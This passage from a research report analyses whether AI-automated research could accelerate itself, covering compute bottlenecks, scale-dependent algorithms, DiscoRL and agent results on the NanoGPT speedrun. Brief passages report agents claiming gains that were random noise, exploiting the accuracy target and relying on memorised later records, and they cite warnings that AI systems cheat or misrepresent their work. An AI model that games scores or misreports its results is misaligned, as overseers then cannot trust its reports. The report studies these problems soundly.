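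Davidson also uses history to argue that near-frontier experiments are not the bottleneck. Frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so he infers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it hasn't. But the number each leading company can run may not have fallen, even if the world's total has. A company that spends 100 times as much on each model can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size if its research budget has also grown 100-fold.

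Davidson also points out that laboratories can improve AI in different ways, and that some need few large experiments, such as building better software around a finished model or using models to generate training data. He expects AI researchers to switch to whichever methods make the best use of abundant labour, so an obstacle to one method needn't stop progress. This would make ρ less negative for research as a whole than for any fixed method. Switching methods would help less if those that save compute also run out of improvements early, as work on kernels may.

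### Cheaper experiments as algorithms improve

Davidson's strongest argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute that each experiment needs. Suppose a laboratory splits 1,000 units of compute equally between 100 experiments at 5 units each and 500 AI researchers at 1 unit each. If A doubles and the compute needed per experiment and per researcher halves, the same machines can run 200 experiments and 1,000 researchers.

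The production function has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles the output. With experiments and researchers each multiplied by A,

F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L)

where F is the right-hand side of the formula for Y. This holds for any ρ. The ratio of experiments to researchers never changes, so research never gets close to the ceiling, and the condition for acceleration is again that r must be above 1.

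If algorithms were increasing the research done with each unit of compute, the effective price of compute fell faster than the rental price Whitfill and Wu used. Their σ estimate of 2.58 for plain compute would then be too high, although the corrected value would still be above 1.

However, the compute needed for an experiment may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, because experiments consist largely of training and running AI researchers is inference. If labour and experiments are complements, the one that improves more slowly eventually limits the pace of research. The compute needed to run an AI researcher does seem to be falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If the compute needed for an experiment falls more slowly, laboratories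 will have more and more researchers per experiment.

The argument also assumes that experiments stay at a fixed capability level. If a laboratory uses each gain in A to train a more capable model, an experiment at 1% of frontier size takes as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu note that the gain then cancels out, because A raises effective training compute and effective research compute in the same proportion.

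A laboratory could avoid this for a while by holding its models at today's capability. It would train them with less and less compute, and use the compute saved to run more automated researchers and more experiments. The researchers would increase in number but not in ability, much as in Ord's "efficiency explosion". Once A had risen far enough, the laboratory could use the accumulated gain in one large training run.

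### A model without the ceiling

A model of automated research at constant compute, posted on a forum in 2026, drops the constant-elasticity function altogether. It argues that the function describes how labour and compute combine at a given moment, while acceleration depends on how accumulating ideas make the same machines more productive over time. In simplified form, the model is

dS/dt = c × S^(x + y − d)

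where S is the stock of ideas and c is a constant that includes the fixed supply of compute. The exponent x now stands for how much new ideas raise the output of experiment compute, y for how much they raise the output of AI researchers, and d for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if x + y − d is greater than 1. With x = 0.5, y = 0.9 and d = 0.3, for instance, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates slowly. If ideas stopped making experiments cheaper, x would be zero, the sum would fall to 0.6 and growth would slow down.

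The model makes it easier to see that a fixed number of machines doesn't imply a fixed amount of research. But because x and y add, better researchers can make up for any shortfall in experiments, as they can when ρ is 0. If x is zero and y is large enough, research in this model accelerates forever with the same number of experiments. With ρ at −0.2, the pace of research could never exceed 32 times today's. The production function also fits inside a growth equation, as in Whitfill and Wu's model, so the two approaches are compatible.

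According to the forum post, y is probably the most important unknown. Nobody can measure it yet, and no other field offers a precedent, because discoveries in most fields don't make the researchers more productive.

Davidson allows for a ceiling in his forecast. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That is nearly 17 doublings of A, about twice as many as unlimited researchers achieved in a year in the earlier example, where the compute needed per experiment never fell. He expects compute to matter little while AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, and much more beyond 100,000 times. But at 1,000 times, the pace with ρ at −0.2 is already only a third of what it would be with ρ at 0.

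His forecast relies heavily on small experiments giving useful answers about large models. Small experiments may be least informative about the most valuable discoveries. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

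## Do better algorithms need more training compute to pay off?

A shortage of experiment compute makes discoveries harder to find, and a shortage of training compute could also make each discovery less valuable. Growth models of the self-improvement loop usually leave out the second effect, because they assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency, A, is worth the same multiple of training compute at every scale. Under this assumption, a method that halves the compute needed to train a small model also halves it for a huge one. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of training compute, the method shifts the whole curve to the left without changing its slope.

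The models rely on this assumption in two ways. They use the historical growth of A to forecast a period when training compute stays constant, though researchers measured that growth while training runs were getting several times larger each year. They also use the slope of the scaling curve to estimate how much capability rises with A. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this can mislead if better algorithms help large runs most.

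### Most changes bring small gains

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In total, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

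They started with a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters and ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text as well as the original.

| Component | Alternative | Compute saved by the component |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87-fold |
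| AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

The combined gain was smaller than these numbers suggest. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate a Transformer from 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but they measured only 1.33-fold. Reverting a single component exaggerates how much it contributed, because the rest of the system was designed to work with it.

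They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the standard network for language before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, whereas a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. At this small scale, the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total gain to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

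### Two changes help more as training runs grow

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They fitted

L − 1.9 = k × C^(−α)

where L is the error in predicting text, C is training compute, k is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times the compute therefore removes 19% of a Transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of an LSTM's, and the gap between them widens with scale. To match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ operations, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it needs 29 times as much, and by extrapolation it needs 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's training runs.

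The other components barely affected the exponent. It was 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer, close to the modern Transformer's, and changing the optimiser also made little difference.

A second change that matters more at scale is how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, a team led by Kaplan recommended spending most of any increase on model size. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow about equally. With 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the size of a notable training run in 2023, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give:

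| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion |

At that scale the newer rule saves a factor of 3.7, whereas at 10²⁰ operations it saves only about 1.2. (Nobody knows how many developers actually followed the older rule, so its historical effect is uncertain.)

In the extrapolation to 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7-fold, and all the other included changes for 2.6-fold. Together, these multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings of A. The first two changes account for 10.3 of those doublings, or 88%.

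The total is very uncertain because no training run in the study came close to the scale of 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding the error at 10¹⁶ operations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The same two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of it. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since researchers have put less work into scaling them than into scaling Transformers.

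The 88% could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold at large scale. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

### How fast is progress at a fixed scale?

Cunningham and colleagues take from this work that training for text prediction became 1.5 times more efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier, or about 76-fold and 22,000-fold over 11 years. The 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct works out at 2.1 times a year.

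For the same growth in research effort, replacing 2.5 with 1.5 cuts the estimated returns to research, r, by more than half. The central estimate for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.8, even before any correction for experiment compute.

But a laboratory whose compute stopped growing would still be working at the frontier, so the small-scale rate isn't quite right either. The laboratory would already get the full benefit of Transformers at that scale, so what matters is how much new methods could add. Past rates don't show this because they depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year and invented nothing, the model's efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

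Forethought uses an earlier version of these results to estimate how much efficiency would have risen between 2017 and 2025 if compute had stayed fixed. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so the 13-month doubling time is an average over one large jump and very little progress afterwards.

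### Finding a method and benefiting from it

Josephson and his collaborators distinguish compute-independent innovations, which help about equally in small and large models, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models a lot but bring little benefit to small ones, or even make them worse. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the preprint behind his article, puts the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and sparse attention (which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones) in the compute-dependent group.

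They tested several innovations on small versions of GPT-2, the larger of which had about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent innovations (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to do the Transformer's central calculation) together made training about 3.5 times more efficient. The compute-dependent innovations harmed the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. For the Transformer itself, they relied on published results, which suggest a 20- to 50-fold gain. Josephson guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for about 99% of the total historical gain.

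Their classification rests mostly on the literature, and two small model sizes can't show much about scaling. But multi-query attention, which was introduced in 2019 and reduces the memory a model needs, shows how a small test can mislead. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it made much longer inputs practical but performed worse than the original design on inputs of the same length, though later variants recovered most of the loss. An automated researcher that tested it only on short texts would probably have rejected it.

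However, discovering a method that helps at large scale doesn't always take large-scale compute. The original base Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, about a four-thousandth of the 2023 run in the example above, and it matched a competing model that had used 23 times as much compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models. He estimates that developers could have produced half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight modern chips. Since most innovations bring small gains, that half could account for much less than half of the progress.

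### What happens if training compute stops growing

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of capability, C. The conventional one is

C = A × T

where T is training compute. The alternative is an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. In the table, A rises a hundredfold while T stays at 10, except in the last row, where T also rises tenfold.

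| A | T | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the conventional model, capability rises a hundredfold along with A. In the alternative model, it rises tenfold and then stops, because A has overtaken T. Further research only produces methods that the laboratory can't yet use. When compute then grows tenfold, capability jumps a hundredfold, because the laboratory benefits from the extra machines and the unused methods at the same time.

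In the alternative model, once A passes T, further algorithm research stops making the AI researchers more capable, so it no longer speeds itself up that way. Research that reduced the compute needed to run models could still increase the number of AI researchers.

Forecasters could easily mistake one model for the other. They usually can't observe A, so they calculate it as C ÷ T. If the alternative is right and algorithms are always ahead of compute, then C equals T², and C ÷ T equals T. Measured algorithmic progress would then grow as fast as spending on compute, even in years when nobody discovered anything.

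A complete halt is unlikely in practice. Gundlach and colleagues found a sizeable gain from the Transformer even in tiny training runs, and the gain grew gradually as the runs got larger. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the likelier explanation.

### Did growing compute shape the research?

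Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern: researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. A laboratory has little reason to look for an algorithm that needs a thousand times more compute than it will ever have, and couldn't test one anyway. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might turn to methods that get more out of smaller runs, as some academic groups already do. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. If this explanation is right, progress at small scale was slow more because researchers focused on large runs than because there was little to find.

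Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested components that modern language models use, so they were unlikely to include a method that helped only small models.

To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know how much work went into improving small runs. An improvement of 1.5 times a year could be good progress if few people were working on it, but would suggest that there was less to find if many were. A direct test would give some research teams a fixed training budget for several years and others a growing one, then measure every new method at several scales. If the teams with fixed budgets kept finding large gains at their own scale, that would support directed technical change. If their progress slowed no matter how many researchers joined, compute would be the more likely limit. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at more than one scale,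 which would provide part of this evidence.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a rough natural experiment, because American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train. A Llama model that performed no better took 30.8 million GPU-hours on more powerful chips. This suggests that a shortage can lead researchers to save compute. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods were compute-dependent, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

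Forethought argues that algorithms' dependence on scale could even make a fast feedback loop more likely. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms useful, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at a level nobody has explored. Automated researchers who started with much larger training runs than today's might find many improvements without any further growth in compute. This is speculative, but it means the slow historical rate of progress at fixed compute isn't necessarily an upper limit.

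### How much of the progress came from data

Some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of the recent gains. His main example is Qwen3, which he says has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the much weaker Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of artificial maths problems, code and test-like questions. Millidge bases this on experience in the field and presents no detailed measurements.

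He proposed testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this test using public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Changing both made it about 15 times more efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times per year. This is well below the 44-fold gain expected if the separate gains multiplied.

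These results don't contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, who measured how well models predict a fixed kind of text. Data chosen to teach maths or coding does little to improve scores on that measure. Patel and Han also think their experiment understates the value of better designs, many of which were meant to keep very large training runs stable.

Improvements to training data suit automated research because AI systems can often test them by training small models on different datasets. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much can be gained by selecting better. Small tests can also overstate the benefit of a change, the opposite of what happened with the Transformer. Forethought cites a study that found that filtering out poor text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute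 it's best not to filter at all.

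## What have automated searches for algorithms achieved?

Most estimates of the returns to research are based on work done by people. Automated searches have now found improvements in a growing number of cases, so we can compare the compute each search used with the improvement it found. Some of these searches train a neural network to act as the learning algorithm. In others, language models rewrite code and test the result. Whether such searches could speed themselves up depends on how quickly the gains shrink as a search goes on, and on whether improvements found in small tests also help large models.

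### A learning rule found by a machine

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs an update rule, which turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. People worked out the rules behind DQN and similar algorithms by trial and error. DiscoRL, a method from Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025), uses an automated search instead.

In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, serves as the update rule. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for what the agent should do and predict. Training then moves the agent's network towards those targets. The agents also make extra predictions that have no meaning at the start, so the search can discover what is worth predicting.

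The meta-network begins with random weights, so its first targets are useless. The search improves it with a meta-gradient, which measures how a small change in the update rule would change the agent's later performance. For example, suppose an agent has one setting, currently 0, and its error is the square of the distance from 10. The rule moves the setting toward 10 by twice the distance times a step size, which is the rule's only adjustable number. With a step size of 0.1, the setting moves to 2 and the error is 64. With a step size of 0.11, it moves to 2.2 and the error is about 61, so the search increases the step size a little and repeats the test. DiscoRL makes the same kind of calculation for every weight in the meta-network, tracing how the weight affects the agent's updates and how those updates affect the reward the agent later collects.

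Many agents train at once, each in its own game but all with the same meta-network. When the search ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

Oh and colleagues ran the search on the 57 standard Atari games to produce a rule called Disco57, then tested it on two sets of games outside the search, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those two sets to the search and produced Disco103, named after its 103 environments. Both rules also trained agents in Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither search had used. According to the team, DiscoRL beat the best existing algorithms on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. The extra predictions came to track events such as large rewards in the near future.

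The rule became stronger as the team increased the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, and as the search used more experience. It also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than those in the search, which is encouraging for automated research.

### What the search cost and where the rule falls short

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports the scale of the original searches. The search for Disco103 ran for 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, or about 123,000 core-hours. The search for Disco57 used about 600 million steps of play per Atari game, or 34.2 billion in total.

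The team's Atari tests train each new agent for 200 million steps. If both counts use the same unit, the search used as much experience as three full training runs on every game. Suppose the new rule let agents reach a given score with half the steps. Each later run would save 100 million steps, so it would take 342 runs to save as much experience as the search used. This estimate leaves out the computation for meta-gradients, which is also large. A company that trains thousands of agents would easily save more experience than the search used, but one that makes a few huge training runs might not.

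People designed all 103 environments, so a search that keeps needing new ones could run short. Gaspard tried to avoid this by using randomly generated neural networks as games. His search used 16 of them and 225 million steps, less than 1% of the experience used to find Disco57. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better than agents trained with the untrained meta-network on all 26 games he tested, but usually worse than DQN. He ran only one search, so he couldn't tell whether the random games were poor training material or the search was too short.

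He also compared his rule with Disco103 and DQN on six games that people had designed. The agents were small networks that trained for 4 million steps and received a compact description of the game instead of images. The table shows each method's average score across five agents, where higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
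| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 lost to DQN, a 2015 algorithm, on four of the six. DeepMind developed Disco103 for larger networks that learn from images over much longer runs, so its advantage may depend on scale. But the scores varied a lot between agents, and the network, the input and the length of training all differed from those in DeepMind's tests.

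The rule has also had mixed results when two agents learn together. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a human-designed algorithm for teams. In a short navigation task, the Disco103 team improved, but its main agent did worse than before when paired with its original, untrained partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and MAPPO scored 3.0, though MAPPO scored 18.5 with its usual partner.

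DiscoRL also has limits that more compute wouldn't remove. People decided what information the meta-network receives and what it can output, so the search can't find a rule that needs anything else. The search follows a meta-gradient, making many small changes that each help immediately, so it seems unlikely to find an idea that would make results worse before it made them better. It also takes the reward as given, although for many practical tasks the hard part is specifying a good reward.

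DiscoRL doesn't create a self-improvement loop either, because the agents it trains get better at playing games, which doesn't help anyone design the next meta-network.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier paper with Oh as first author, had already presented a rule, learned on toy environments, that carried over to Atari. Comparing its results with DiscoRL's gives some idea of what a better-designed search can add. It is harder to say how much other methods would achieve with the same compute. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a severe lack of comparisons between methods.

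### Language models that rewrite code

A language model can change any part of a program, so its search isn't limited by the form of the update rule. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) collects several cases in which a language model improved code that experts had already worked on.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and builds on the versions that score best. Google reported that it made an important kernel for training Gemini 23% faster. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Both gains apply directly to large systems, so they don't have to carry over from small ones. But a kernel is only part of a training run. If this one took 5% of the run, making it 23% faster would shorten the whole run by just under 1%.

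The researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an agent a program that trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip. Over about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Seven hundred five-minute tests take about 58 hours on one chip, so the search used little compute. Karpathy said the improvements were real and he had missed them himself, but they weren't groundbreaking research. They included adjustments to the optimiser's settings and changes to the random seed, which are unlikely to help anyone else's model.

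In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight chips. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In the spring, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of the agents' contributions, which cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9% by using faster library calls and combining two operations on the chip. The best human contributions saved much more. Muon, a new optimiser, cut training time by 21%.

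### Agents and people on the same budget

These examples are hard to compare with human research because people tend to report successes and often leave out the cost. METR (July 2026) proposed a measure that includes cost, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Its costs include both running the model and running its experiments.

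METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. It first had to estimate what human progress costs. Two leading contributors said they had spent 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind all the recent records, and got a similar figure after correcting for the model's underestimates. It settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This estimate is very uncertain, partly because it leaves out the work behind ideas that contributors borrowed from published research.

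Human progress seemed surprisingly steady, with each 1% improvement taking about the same effort as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the growth equation, this means β, the exponent for how much harder improvements get to find, is close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The earliest records cost only about $200 per 1% improvement, because people were mostly applying techniques that others had already developed.

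METR then ran six models as independent agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days and use 32 chips for experiments. The agents often reported progress that was only random variation in training time, so METR retested every claimed improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster.

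We can use METR's horizons to work out how quickly the gains shrank. METR calculated the horizons under three assumptions about the cost of human progress. At the horizon, the agent and the human have made the same gain, so dividing the horizon by the human cost of a 1% gain gives the agent's percentage gain at that level of spending.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Opus 4.8 gain by then | GPT-5.5 horizon | GPT-5.5 gain by then |
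|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

For GPT-5.5, spending four times as much after the first $2,300 brought almost no further improvement. Opus 4.8 gained about a tenth of a percentage point after $3,300. Its last horizon is above the $10,000 limit, so that figure is presumably based on the assumption that the gains had stopped. At METR's central estimate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% improvement.

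Some of the gains were also of little use. The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks that depended on the exact accuracy target, such as stopping the run the moment it reached the target. He described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would help less with other models. But he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the data-loading code, which the agent came up with after measuring where each step lost time.

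The agents ran experiments very wastefully. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, or $7,000 to $9,000 of a $10,000 budget. One human contributor had spent about $3,000 on computing across 18 records, less than $170 each, and one contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A fixed supply of compute would limit agents much sooner than people if the agents need 40 or 50 times as much experiment compute for an improvement of similar size. METR blames its own setup, which gave the agents constant access to all 32 chips. It expects a better setup to cut the cost a lot, but not to raise the largest speed-up the agents can find.

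The results cover autonomous work on one small problem. People working with agents might do better than either alone. The starting record also already included some improvements by AI systems, which probably left fewer easy ones to find.

### Why running an agent twice doesn't help twice as much

Even if an agent can beat a human on a $1,000 budget, a laboratory that ran it ten times would not get ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty explain why by comparing research to picking apples. An agent is like a cheap robot that picks quickly but can only reach the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree.

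Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, x the spending on people and y the spending on agents. People find improvements at rate u and agents at rate v. The share still undiscovered is

h × e^(−ux − vy) + (1 − h) × e^(−ux)

The first term covers the low branches, where both are picking, and the second covers the high branches, where only people can.

For example, suppose that agents can reach 20% of the improvements and that, for each $1,000 spent, u is 0.02 and v is 0.5. The table shows the share of all improvements that each would find alone.

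| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| $4,000 | 17.3% | 7.7% |
| $11,000 | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| $50,000 | 20.0% | 63.2% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $11,100. But a sensible laboratory would switch from agents to people much earlier, after spending about $3,600, because from then on people would find more improvements per dollar. By then the agents have found 16.7% of the improvements, and spending another $3,600 on them would add only 2.8 percentage points. METR's NanoGPT results have roughly this shape.

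In Chan and colleagues' growth equation, more researchers always mean faster progress, but in the apple-picking model, even a million copies of the agent can't get past 20%. The limit disappears only when agents can reach everything that people can, an assumption built into the growth equation under full automation. Until then, each new generation of models should bring a burst of progress that soon fades.

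The loop can still speed itself up if the improvements that agents find help to build agents that can find improvements their predecessors couldn't. Suppose one generation finds 10 new improvements, and each enables the next generation to find 1.2 more. The following three generations find 12, 14.4 and 17.3. If each improvement enables only 0.8 more, they find 8, 6.4 and 5.1, and the number keeps shrinking toward zero. The outcome therefore depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond what current agents can find, and the gains from a single generation don't show how many there are.

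Cunningham and Shetty call this dynamic version a proof of concept. It leaves out experiment compute and assumes that human discoveries don't open up new easy gains for agents. From what they call a loose reading of the evidence, they estimate the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. The 1.5% improvement that Opus 4.8 found on NanoGPT is equivalent to about 24 hours of human work, or three working days.

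### A 52-fold speed-up and a 1.5% one

Anthropic reports much larger gains on its own test. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

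The starting point probably explains most of the difference from NanoGPT. If a person can quadruple the speed of a program in a day, it still has easy improvements left. After two years of competition on the NanoGPT record, eight hours of skilled work improved it by only about half a per cent. Cunningham and Shetty mention an even larger gain on a set of programming problems, where an agent made one program 142 times faster by replacing ordinary Python code with a standard mathematical library.

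A 52-fold speed-up doesn't mean that algorithmic efficiency, A, rose 52-fold, because leading laboratories have already optimised their training code heavily and only further improvements count towards A. The comparison between models is more informative, because the task stayed the same. The result improved about 17-fold in eleven months, which suggests that the agents' abilities grew quickly. The speedrun also suggests this, since the older models found nothing and the newer ones found small but real gains. However, Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and no outsider has repeated the test.

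Memorization can also make newer models look better than they are. When METR started some agents from a 2024 speedrun record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used ideas from later records. METR discarded those runs and chose a starting point recent enough that none of the models seemed to have memorized later improvements.

### From small tests to large models

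Some discoveries from small models carry over to much larger ones. People developed Muon on the speedrun's model of 124 million parameters, and Kimi K2's developers later adopted it for a model with a trillion parameters. None of the agents' contributions to the speedrun has had similar success so far, but they are much more recent.

Anthropic describes a more ambitious project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how far a method raised the stronger model's performance from the weak supervisor's level towards the level reached by training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment and shared findings with each other, but people chose the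 problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

That is a serious weakness for self-improvement, because a method has to work on the next large model before it can produce a better researcher. But the evidence comes from only one project, and methods that humans discover often fail at larger scale too.

There is less evidence on research without a fixed score. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also warn that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Without a reliable score, someone has to check such work by hand, which could take up much of the time that automation saves.

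Even with a clear score, some ideas are very expensive to test. A run of the NanoGPT speedrun takes less than two minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas and repeat the promising ones to rule out luck. But METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they can tell whether a change to a frontier model's pre-training helps. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to do relatively badly at pre-training.

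## How large a speed-up do current measurements and models imply?

Agents' gains on small test problems don't show how much faster a whole laboratory improves its models. Researchers have tried to estimate this either by measuring how strong the self-improvement loop is now or by simulating what would happen after AI systems took over all the research. By the best available measurement, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain an acceleration. The best-known simulation gives several years of progress within one year, but most of that progress comes from an assumed jump in speed at the start.

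### The loop as measured in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their condition for acceleration, which is that the product of the return to research, the research response and the capability response must exceed 1.

One estimate of the return to research comes from comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate for language models. Staff at the leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips also grew about threefold a year. Research effort therefore grew about as fast as algorithmic efficiency, so the return is about 1.

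Their capability response is about 6.5, so doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

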